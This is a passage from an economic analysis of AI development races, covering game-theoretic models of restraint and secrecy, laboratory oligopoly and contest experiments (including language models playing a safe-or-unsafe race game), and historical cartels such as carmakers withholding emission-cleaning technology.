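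Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and at a hazard of 0.7 racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close *g* gets to the firms' top speed.

The effect of the prize structure depends on whether α rises along with β. If only β rises, so that a rival's progress hurts more, mutual racing becomes less profitable and the lower cutoff falls. A prize that depends more on relative position would probably raise both, as a higher γ does in *Racing to Ruin* when the firms are level. If both rise by 0.5, the lower cutoff stays at 0.5 while the upper one rises from 1 to 1.25. Pacing remains possible in theory, but racing is an equilibrium at more levels of danger.

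### How long firms can hide their progress

AI firms usually have models that they have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by supposing that a new capability stays hidden for a lag *L*, until the firm deploys it and it becomes public. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival sees anything. The rival then races too, but never closes the gap.

The longest lag that pacing can survive is the one at which the profit from secretly racing, *B*(*L*), equals the profit from pacing. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, *r* = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.7, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4, and

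*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.2*L*))/2.2 + e^(−2.2*L*)/2.7.

The first term is the defector's profit while its rival still paces, and the second is its profit once both race. Setting *B*(*L*) equal to 0.4 gives e^(−2.2*L*) = 0.648, so *L* is about 0.20. At that lag, for as long as the race lasts, the defector's lead keeps its profit about 10 percent above what it would earn in a level race. The next table changes one feature of the example at a time.

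| | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.20 |
| Hazard of 0.9 instead of 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Safety research at speed 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Discount rate of 5 instead of 3 | 0.11 |
| α = 2.5 and β = 1.5, for a prize more sensitive to relative position | 0.12 |

Converting these figures into months requires choosing how long one unit of time is. If one unit is ten years, the original example has a discount rate of 30 percent a year, a hazard of 7 percent a year and a longest lag of about two years. If one unit is two years, the longest lag is less than five months, but the firms discount future profits at 150 percent a year. The direction of the effects is more useful than their size. Less secrecy is enough to break down restraint when firms are impatient, when relative position matters more, and when safety research is slower.

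The lag before firms learn of each other's progress matters only between the two cutoffs. Firms cannot sustain pacing below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, while above the upper one they can sustain it at any lag. Mutual racing is still possible at every lag in this version, so transparency makes restraint possible but does not ensure it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators placed inside the firms could shorten the lag.

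This version of the model assumes that a hidden capability earns nothing and endangers no one until the firm deploys it, which fits poorly with the fear that internal AI systems could cause a disaster. If hidden capabilities were dangerous too, a firm that secretly raced would face the danger before it earned any extra profit, which might discourage it. But if it raced anyway, its rival would be in danger while still believing that both were pacing.

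### Two kinds of observability

In the one-shot models, publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because a firm that learns it has a close rival can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, better information usually makes restraint easier, but it is a different kind of information. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm already knows how far its rival has got if the rival has kept developing, but needs to learn whether it has stopped. When firms can see this, stopping becomes more attractive, because the other firm can respond by stopping too.

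Information about a rival's capabilities overlaps in practice with information about its speed, since two measurements of capabilities taken close together reveal both. A single test result published just before a final push would resemble the one-shot models, because rivals would learn that the race was close but have no time to respond to a slowdown. Frequent measurements over several years would be closer to the dynamic models.

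How quickly a rival can detect a firm's decision also depends on whether the decision is to slow down or to speed up. A firm that has slowed down wants its rival to know, so it could shorten the lag on its own by opening its records to outside checks. If a firm is secretly racing, however, shortening the lag requires access that it would prefer to refuse.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

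A leader can also offer its rival something in exchange for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models two states competing to develop a transformative form of AI. Each period, a state that does research may make a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery may win the race.

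Under the model's deal, the laggard does no research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to win the race. Both face fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

A deal not to race sometimes holds only when the gap between the firms is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader breaks the deal because it no longer fears being overtaken. Both keep the deal only when the gap is exactly two. If the loser of the race loses 1 per period instead of 4, no gap works, because the leader has too little to lose from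 a race. Higher stakes can therefore support restraint in this example by making the leader willing to give something up to avoid a race. When the ordinary benefits of new discoveries are small, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, since a distant laggard gains little from doing its own research.

Paying the laggard cash not to race can fail where sharing technology works. Cash does not stop the gap from widening, and the leader may eventually be so far ahead that it can stop paying without risking a race. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still has a chance, so the leader has no reason to start paying. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise.

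Stafford and Trager find that the deal can survive even if one side cannot monitor the other. A laggard that does secret research still has to pay for it, and an accident may expose the research. If the leader's discoveries are hidden, it can promise to share one at fixed intervals. But after a run of bad luck, it may have nothing left to share, and the laggard will treat the missed delivery as cheating. Restraint can therefore break down even when neither side cheats, as in Green and Porter's price wars.

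The draft's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The treaty shows that such a bargain is possible, but the countries negotiated it openly and accepted international inspections. A similar deal between AI firms would also be explicit, so the treaty is little evidence that firms could hold back tacitly. Fudenberg and Koh also mention another GovAI paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), in which Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe study a race to use a risky technology where players can learn more by waiting.

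### Where the assumptions matter

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms with the same abilities and the same profit function, and no other firm can enter. A third firm makes trust harder to establish, as in the coordination game. If the payoffs in the trust example stayed the same and one rival that never stopped were enough to prevent restraint, a firm would need about 42 percent confidence in each of two independent rivals, compared with 17 percent in a single rival.

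In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind races until it catches up and then paces with the leader. A new entrant that kept racing after it caught up could have an effect similar to that of the rival that never stops. It would also catch up sooner if the leaders slowed down.

The market-share example also assumes that the firms agree about the danger. Suppose instead, with γ at 1, that one firm believes the hazard is half as great as its rival does. If the more worried firm stopped at 3.5, the other would continue to about 4.4. The more worried firm would foresee this and might keep going too, because its own progress adds no danger while its rival is ahead. So a disagreement about risk could take both firms further than the more worried one thinks safe.

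*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that stopping removes the danger. If the danger instead persists at whatever level the firms have reached, continuing hurts them only by raising the hazard further. A firm then stops when the growth in profit from edging ahead is no more than λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. With κ at 0.4, this ratio can never exceed 0.4. When γ is 1, the growth in profit is always 0.8, so the firms never stop. A higher but constant background risk further weakens the incentive to stop, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

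*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety research can eventually remove the danger but moves at a fixed speed, so a firm that slows down cannot accelerate it by moving researchers into safety. If it could, a pause would be shorter and restraint easier to sustain than the model implies. The model also treats the speed of safety research as public knowledge. Real firms might disagree about how much safety research had achieved, so a firm could think it was pacing while its rival thought that firm was racing.

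## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

When restraint and racing are both equilibria, experiments can show which one people reach when they play for money. In a typical oligopoly experiment, students act as firms, choose prices or quantities over many rounds, and take home some of the profit. The experimenter can add firms or let them talk while keeping the rest of the market the same.

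### Two firms, three firms and four

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier experiments on quantity competition and reports new ones with two, three, four and five firms. Pairs of firms held back output somewhat. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as firms would in a single round. Groups of four or five never held back, and typically produced at least that much.

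There are roughly three frontier AI firms, so it matters whether three firms behave more like two or more like four. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) pooled the results of published experiments and added two of their own, with 368 participants. They found that tacit collusion declines from two firms to three and again from three to four. Earlier studies had not established the second decline.

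The decline can be very steep when firms compete on price. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had students set prices for firms selling a product that cost nothing to make. In each market, 300 simulated customers would each pay up to 100 for the product, and all bought from the firm with the lowest price. Each market lasted at least 20 periods, after which each further period had a 5/6 chance of taking place. The students first played without contact. In a second phase, they could type messages to one another for a minute before setting each price.

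| Average selling price | 2 firms | 4 firms | 6 firms | 8 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chat | 50.4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| With chat | 93.5 | 81.3 | 65.0 | 55.2 |

Four price-setting firms could sustain a price of 100 in equilibrium, because the continuation probability of 5/6 was above their critical discount factor of 3/4. Without chat, however, their prices were near zero within about five periods. Even pairs of firms almost never reached the top price, and their prices were nearly always between 2 and 98.

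Some students tried to lead prices up. With eight firms, the average asking price was 29, but the lowest price, at which all the sales took place, averaged about 1. Fonseca and Normann attribute the difference mainly to high prices that students posted as signals, which were more frequent in the larger groups. These signals cost very little because even the firm that made the sales earned almost nothing. An AI firm that pauses alone gives up revenue, which may make its signal more convincing but also harder to sustain while it waits for rivals to respond.

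Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) survey experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and describe a similar gap between what is possible in equilibrium and what people do. In these experiments, the chance of another round serves as the discount factor. Cooperation becomes more common as that chance rises, particularly once it is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. But many subjects still defect unless cooperating would be worthwhile even for someone who seriously doubts that the other player will cooperate.

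A rough calculation for Fonseca and Normann's markets shows how quickly those doubts can add up. It assumes that a student in the first period, with about 25 periods ahead, either asks for 100 or undercuts at 99, that any undercutting brings the price down to zero for good, and that the rivals decide independently. With one rival, asking for 100 is better if the rival is at least 4 percent likely to do the same. With three rivals, each must be about 40 percent likely to do so, and with five rivals about 63 percent. The students also had to guess, without speaking, that 100 was the price to aim for. AI firms have no such obvious number when they decide how fast to go.

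*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* provides some evidence against the idea that each extra rival makes firms less trusting. Its experiment on quantity competition kept the incentive to collude constant while changing the number of firms, and the number had no direct effect on output or profit. If extra rivals reduced trust, larger groups should still have done worse. The result fits better with the simpler view that extra firms matter because they make defection more tempting.

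### What talking adds

When Fonseca and Normann let students chat, the price rose in all 24 markets, although nothing bound the students to what they wrote. Eight firms with chat did slightly better than two firms without it. This is surprising because, under the standard theory, eight price-setting firms need a discount factor of at least 7/8 to sustain collusion, and the experiment's was 5/6. Many students in the eight-firm markets kept their promises about price even though the theory gave them no reason to.

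Groups of four gained the most from talking. Their average price rose by 75 points, compared with 54 for groups of eight and 43 for pairs, who gained less because they were already doing fairly well without talking. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a similar comparison for quantity competition with two, four and six firms. They argue that the conditions that make collusion easy may also make a cartel unnecessary, because firms can already earn more than the competitive profit without one. If so, firms would have the most reason to seek an explicit agreement when their group is slightly too large to collude without one, which could describe the frontier AI firms.

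Communication can keep prices higher even after it ends. Fonseca and Normann ran six more four-firm markets in the opposite order, with chat first and silence afterwards. In the silent phase the price averaged 67, compared with 6 in the markets that started without chat. The size of this effect is uncertain because the six markets varied widely and the price drifted down over time (the difference has a p-value of 0.055). Practice alone does not explain the difference, since markets with two silent phases averaged 3 in the first and 6 in the second. Restraint that looks tacit may therefore depend on an earlier conversation.

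Even with chat, the students struggled to restore an agreement after it broke down. After the price fell below 99, the chance that it returned to 100 in the next period was 19 percent for two firms, 9 percent for four, 4 percent for six and 1 percent for eight. Fonseca and Normann also cite two experiments that bear on Farrell and Maskin's worry that renegotiation weakens punishment. Neither showed less cooperation when subjects could renegotiate, and in one, price agreements became more likely.

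How well firms coordinate depends heavily on what they can say to each other. Fonseca and Normann report that in earlier experiments one-sided messages, such as a firm's announcement of its own price, typically lost their effect over time, while discussion among all the firms could keep prices up. A chief executive who announces a slowdown is closer to the one-sided case. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) distinguishes hard information, which rivals can verify, from soft information, which they cannot. Soft information raised prices substantially, while hard information raised them only slightly. So AI firms that published test results might coordinate less well than firms that discussed their plans. But subjects in price and quantity experiments can usually see what their rivals have just done. AI firms often cannot, so verified information may be more useful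 to them.

*Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* used machine learning to sort subjects' chat messages by topic. Subjects who could face sanctions were less likely to discuss price-fixing openly, and prices were lower when the talk was less explicit. Vague public statements about the pace of AI development may therefore be less effective for coordination than frank discussion.

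### From students to firms

Fonseca and Normann's students earned an average of £13.71 for about an hour's work. A student may keep a promise, or undercut a stranger for fun, when the difference is a few pence. A firm deciding whether to postpone a model has billions at stake, and its managers answer to a board and investors. Experiments with managers as subjects partly address this difference. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude* describes one study of quantity competition in which, without communication, two firms colluded more often than three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers who took part. Larger stakes and professional experience might raise or lower the number of firms that can hold back, and these experiments do not show which.

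The length of the game also matters. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated a study in which quantity-setting firms competed hard for the first 25 to 50 periods but slowly became more collusive over 1,200. They found the same slow change with two firms, but with four, no market became permanently collusive and average output always stayed above the single-round level. This suggests that lack of time is not the only reason four-firm groups fail to collude in shorter experiments. The short games may also be the better guide to AI, because a firm that makes four major decisions a year about training and release would take about six years to make 25 of them and 300 years to make 1,200.

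Restraint is easier in the laboratory than in the AI industry in some respects. Subjects typically learn what everyone did as soon as a period ends, no newcomer can enter, and the firms usually have identical costs. In other respects it is harder. The students in Fonseca and Normann's markets were anonymous to each other and had no reputation to protect outside the room, while the leaders of AI firms know one another and will deal with each other again. Fonseca and Normann warn against reading their figures as exact predictions, and agree with an earlier warning that there is no number of firms beyond which every market becomes competitive. The direction of the effect is much better supported than any particular threshold, since it appears under both price and quantity competition.

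### People in races for a prize

Contest experiments, unlike oligopoly experiments, offer a prize that ends the rivalry. Subjects in them commonly spend more than the equilibrium amount, according to a survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015). If AI firms shared this tendency, the spending shares predicted by contest theory would be too low, although a firm that loses money year after year has more reason to correct its overspending than a student in an experiment does.

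Few of these experiments let players go faster by accepting more danger. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built a game with this trade-off for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They cite a patent-race experiment by Zizzo (2002) as a rare earlier experiment with repeated choices under uncertainty. They also note that people in other contests often take more risk when their chance of winning is low or when the winner gets a larger share of the reward.

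Domingos and Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs, each playing a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Both players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

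Only the winner risked a setback (or both players, if they tied). A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Its chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

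The next table gives a player's expected earnings when both players make the same choice in every round and the race lasts nine rounds, the average length under these rules. The last row gives the share of Unsafe choices that people made from the second round onwards.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
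| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe choices by participants | 64% | 56% | 56% |

When the maximum is 10 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does. When it is 60 or 90 percent, the choice is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival. A player should choose Safe if the chance that the rival will do the same is above 68 percent when the maximum is 60 percent, or above 3 percent when the maximum is 90 percent. People in the 90 percent group therefore had far more reason to hold back.

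Domingos and Han's main preregistered prediction was that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, but the two groups behaved almost identically. Their second was that people who like gambling would choose Unsafe more often. Participants also picked one of six paid gambles in a separate task, and their picks did not predict their choices in the race.

The rules of the race may explain part of the first failure. A tiny lead was enough to win the whole prize. Against a rival who always chose Safe, someone who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win by half a step, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback even in the 90 percent group. That strategy is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. A higher maximum risk therefore does little to discourage a single well-timed Unsafe choice, although it does penalize choosing Unsafe constantly.

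Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often than the others. But they recruited it later, and about 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the differences in risk had no statistically significant effect.

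The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis that Domingos and Han ran after their planned tests had failed. Their main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. For a player who had just chosen Safe and otherwise had a 50 percent chance of switching to Unsafe, the rival's Unsafe choice is associated with a rise to about 65 percent. In the statistical model they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others, the rise is only to about 57 percent and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). A trigger strategy requires this kind of retaliation, but a player who copies a rival out of fear of losing looks the same in the data as one who is punishing it.

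The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the player further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players further ahead more likely to choose it again. Domingos and Han caution that these associations may not be causal, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

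Patent-race theory predicts that a firm well behind will give up, but players in this experiment had no reason to. Running faster cost nothing and paid more in every round, and losers faced no danger. An AI firm, by contrast, has to pay for chips and staff to speed up. The risk in this game was also private, unlike the shared risk of a disaster. Players could protect themselves by staying behind and did not have to worry about what a reckless rival might do to them. We can therefore learn little from the results about whether a shared danger would make people hold back.

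### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, had language models play the same race and extended it to groups of three, four and five. Researchers would like to use such simulations because a model can play thousands of races cheaply and no laboratory can recruit the heads of the AI firms. Pham and colleagues present their results as exploratory.

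The models differed widely in two-player races. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54 percent, but its choices were hard to predict from what its rival had done.

The models also responded differently to danger. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Gemini 3 Flash's share of Unsafe choices fell from 100 percent to 54 percent over the same range, and GPT-5-nano's hardly changed. When Pham and colleagues grouped the opening rounds into eleven typical patterns, people used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A simulated industry of copies of one model would therefore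 lack the mix of cautious and aggressive players that a real one may have.

Only two small OpenAI models played in the larger groups without added instructions about their attitude to risk. They played against copies of themselves in 180 races. The last two rows of the table give each player's earnings per round under the rules for larger groups.

| | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
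| Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| Earnings per round if all choose Safe | 0.33 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Earnings per round if all choose Unsafe | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Neither model's rate of racing rose or fell steadily as the group grew. These races also don't isolate the effect of group size, because other conditions change with it. With five players, everyone loses money in each round if all choose Safe, and the prize for a tie is worth only 20 to each player, compared with 33 when there are three. The prompt also gets longer with each rival, since it describes them all. At every group size, the difference between the two models is several times larger than any change within either model. Pham and colleagues conclude that they cannot identify a group-size effect.

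It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and looked up the payoff for a single round without error. But it was right only 37 percent of the time when reconstructing the current state of the race, 22 percent when updating that state after a move, and 17 percent when calculating an expected payoff. A model cannot respond sensibly to being ahead if it loses track of who is ahead. Qwen was not one of the seven models they compared with people, and larger models may do much better. Until someone gives those seven models the same test, their choices are weak evidence of strategy.

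Small changes in wording also affected play. Pham and colleagues replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in eight ways, without changing any payoff. In the most extreme case, Qwen's choices over a whole race differed by 34 percentage points between two versions. However, Qwen again did badly on questions about the game, so it may not have understood what it was playing.

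Assigning a personality had an even larger effect. Across the seven models tested for this, replacing the most cautious description of the company's executive with the most daring one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. In the larger groups, the description also changed how GPT-5-nano responded to its position. Without a description, it chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With the most daring descriptions, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Part of that reversal is probably mechanical, because a model that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and is therefore more often in the lead.

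## The record of other concentrated industries

Students in a market experiment can hold back only on price or output. Real firms also choose what to develop and when to sell it, but few cases are known in which rivals held back technology together. Two of the best documented cases, one in the United States and one in Germany, involve equipment for cleaning car exhaust.

### Two cases of withheld safeguards

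In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Exhaust fumes caused about 60 percent of American air pollution, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, and the federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together on devices to reduce the fumes. The department accused the firms of using this cooperation to delay the devices, starting as early as 1953.

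*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) describes the government's allegation that carmakers conspired to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents on it from others. According to the complaint, they shared their own patents without royalties under a 1955 agreement and installed new devices only on dates they had chosen together. Such terms would remove the advantage of being first, because the inventor of a better device would have to share it and then wait for its rivals before selling it. They would also make cheating easy to detect, since anyone can check whether a new car has the device.

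Nobody proved the case in court. Before suing, the government presented evidence to a grand jury for eighteen months, but the jury issued no indictment. The carmakers refused to admit liability, and they settled with the government in October 1969 after eight months of negotiation. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission control and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The ban on sharing information suggests how the government thought each firm kept track of the others' research. ELR's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) reports that an appeals court later dismissed antitrust suits by 22 states over what they called a sixteen-year conspiracy. The alleged conspiracy, whose length was also never proved, ended with the government's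 suit and the settlement.

The German case is better established, because all the firms acknowledged their part in it. Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021) describes regular meetings where engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution. The competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said in a statement that the firms had the technology to clean exhaust better than European law required, and colluded to limit its use (DW, *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*, 2021). The Commission found that they had agreed on the size of their urea tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills.

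A carmaker can measure the tank in a rival's car only after the car goes on sale, years after the rival's engineers chose the design. The meetings shortened this detection lag by showing each carmaker its rivals' plans while it could still change its own.

The German firms colluded from June 2009 to October 2014, according to Competition Intelligence's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* (2021). The Commission learned of the cartel from Daimler, which avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting it. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. The Commission had never before fined firms solely for colluding to restrict technical development, according to Slaughter and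 May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021).

The offer of immunity lets a firm defect in a way that the standard repeated game leaves out. A firm may gain by reporting an arrangement even if it would gain nothing by selling a cleaner car. Firms that hold back tacitly face less of this risk because they have no agreement to report.

### Why a safeguard is easier to withhold

The German case shows that three carmakers in regular contact could hold back a technology for more than five years. If the American allegations were true, four carmakers did so for much longer. But both cases concern a safeguard, and firms have less reason to defect from holding back safeguards than from holding back capabilities.

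A driver who buys a car with cleaner exhaust gets little of the benefit, most of which goes to other people who breathe the air. A carmaker that defected by selling cleaner cars would have had higher costs and probably few extra customers. If defecting in the first payoff table earned a firm only 10.5 instead of 14, the critical discount factor would fall from 0.67 to 0.20, and even a very impatient firm would hold back. Customers pay for a more capable AI model, so an AI firm can expect to gain much more from defecting than a carmaker could.

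The German firms also had an obvious place to stop, because the law set a minimum standard and each firm could meet it and go no further. AI firms have no comparable stopping point for capabilities.

The closest equivalent in AI would be for firms to avoid competing on safety, each doing only what the law required. By the same reasoning, this would be easier to sustain than a slowdown in capabilities, and it would make the public less safe. Regular safety meetings between AI firms could therefore reduce the firms' effort on safety, even if the meetings began with a good purpose and official encouragement, as in the American case.

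### Firms that fixed prices but not research

Collusion on price does not usually extend to technology or investment. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews many studies of cartels, which are groups of firms that explicitly agree on prices or market shares. In the German coal and Norwegian cement industries, cartel members responded to the higher price by investing more. European steel cartels did restrict investment, but they had specific agreements about how much each member could invest and in what.

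The best evidence on research comes from Britain, which effectively banned price-fixing after 1956. The economist George Symeonidis compared 71 industries that had registered price or output agreements with 80 that had not. Collusion was less common where firms had to spend heavily on research or advertising. When the agreements ended, the number of innovations in research-intensive industries did not change. This suggests that firms had not been holding back research while they fixed prices. Alternatively, tougher competition may have given firms more reason to innovate but less profit to pay for it, so that the two effects cancelled out.

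### How long cartels last and why they collapse

Levenstein and Suslow review nine sets of cartels, whose average durations range from 3.7 years for international cartels between the world wars to 10 years for Japanese export cartels, which had active state support. Individual cartels vary widely. Among 42 international cartels that American or European authorities successfully prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, and about twice as many lasted between four and six years. In Levenstein and Suslow's case studies of 19 industries, the median duration is six years, but the diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

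The table gives the causes of cartel collapse in two of the studies they review and in their own case studies. The percentages in the Griffin column add up to more than 100 because some of those cartels collapsed for several reasons.

| Cause of collapse | Griffin, 54 cartels, 1888–1984 | Suslow, 71 cartels, 1920–1939 | Case studies, 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or disagreement among members | 33% | 24% | Cheating under 10%, bargaining about 25% |
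| New firms or substitute products | 33% | 16% | Over 33% (new firms only) |
| War and other outside shocks | 50% | 42% | 15% (world wars only) |
| Legal action | Included in the row above | 18% | Just over 10% |

Secret cheating, the threat Stigler emphasized, ended only three episodes in the case studies. Cartels more often collapsed because new firms entered or members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed. AI firms could face both problems. Their relative positions change with each new model, and they would have to adjust the terms of restraint without discussing them.

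The threat of retaliation may help explain why cartels rarely collapsed through cheating, since a threat that works need not be carried out. But the cartels that lasted seldom relied on it alone. In seven of the 19 industries, cartels sold through a joint agency, so individual members did not make pricing decisions. Some European cartels sent reports on their orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company that returned the combined figures. When American sugar refiners broke their industry's rules, their rivals usually ignored the violation or matched it, rather than returning to full competition as a trigger strategy requires.

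*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of international cartels, found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to break up on their own. Those with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to break up. Retaliation may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause, since a failing cartel has more violations to punish. The study also supports the theory's emphasis on patience. Market interest rates had little effect on how long cartels lasted, but the study found that financial weakness in a member firm, which may make it value immediate profit more, was an important cause of breakup.

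Firms that coordinate tacitly cannot set up a joint sales agency or negotiate compensation, so the average duration of about five years for explicit agreements is probably too optimistic for AI firms that hold back without one. That average is still far longer than the six-month delay in the opening example, so explicit agreements can last long enough to matter even if most eventually fail.

The effect of the number of firms is less clear in these records than in theory or in the laboratory. In one American sample, 52 percent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of larger ones. Trade associations organized most of the large cartels, which may explain why more of them lasted. In Symeonidis's British data, cartels were most common at intermediate levels of concentration. He suggests that the most concentrated industries may have had firms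 too unequal to agree, or so few firms that they did not need a formal cartel. The second explanation fits the experiments in which pairs of firms gained less from talking than groups of four.

Symeonidis also found collusion most often in markets growing at a moderate rate, as theory would suggest if very fast growth attracts newcomers.

### The cases that leave no record

Most of these figures come from cartels that authorities caught or that registered legally, which can overrepresent long-lasting cartels. Hypothetically, if 100 fragile cartels would each collapse after one year and 100 stable ones would each last for 20, and authorities discovered 5 percent of those still operating each year, they would catch about 5 of the fragile cartels and 64 of the stable ones. Stable cartels would then make up about 93 percent of the known cases, although they are only half of the total.

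Detection also ends stable cartels early, so the ones the authorities catch last about nine years on average instead of 20. All known cases average about eight years, while the 200 cartels would have averaged 10.5 years if left alone. Prosecution therefore makes cartels look more stable in one respect and shorter-lived in another, and researchers don't have the data to calculate the net error.

Historians introduce a different bias by choosing cartels with good records or eventful histories. Levenstein and Suslow note that failed attempts at collusion tend to leave fewer documents and attract less interest. They add that authorities may catch cartels with many members more easily, which would make small groups look less prone to collusion than they are.

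Tacit coordination is even harder to study, because it produces no agreement for a prosecutor or historian to find. Economists can sometimes infer it from prices. Timothy Bresnahan, for example, concluded that American carmakers tacitly colluded on price in 1954 and 1956 but competed in 1955. He could compare what the firms charged with what they would have charged if they had been competing. It is much harder to estimate when a device would have reached the market if nobody had held it back. An industry in which every firm quietly delays a technology may look the same as one in which the technology is difficult to develop.

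The lack of a well-documented case of tacit restraint on technology is therefore only weak evidence that it never happens. The two car cases came to light because the firms were in direct contact, so they cannot show how often firms restrain technology without such contact.

### Evidence of racing

Racing is easier to study than cartels because firms have less reason to hide their efforts to innovate. The pharmaceutical industry is the textbook example of a patent race. After Squibb patented the blood-pressure drug captopril in 1977, rivals produced at least a dozen similar drugs, which critics saw as wasteful duplication.

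Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, tested whether drug companies were racing. They obtained confidential data on spending and results over 20 years from ten companies, five American and five European, that accounted for about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The data separated the companies' work into narrow programmes, such as research on a single class of drug. Cockburn explains the method in OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999), a book on the finances of the drug industry, by comparing drug research to a gold rush. If firms are racing, each should spend more on a programme when its rivals do. Each should also discover less when its rivals succeed, because there is less left to find.

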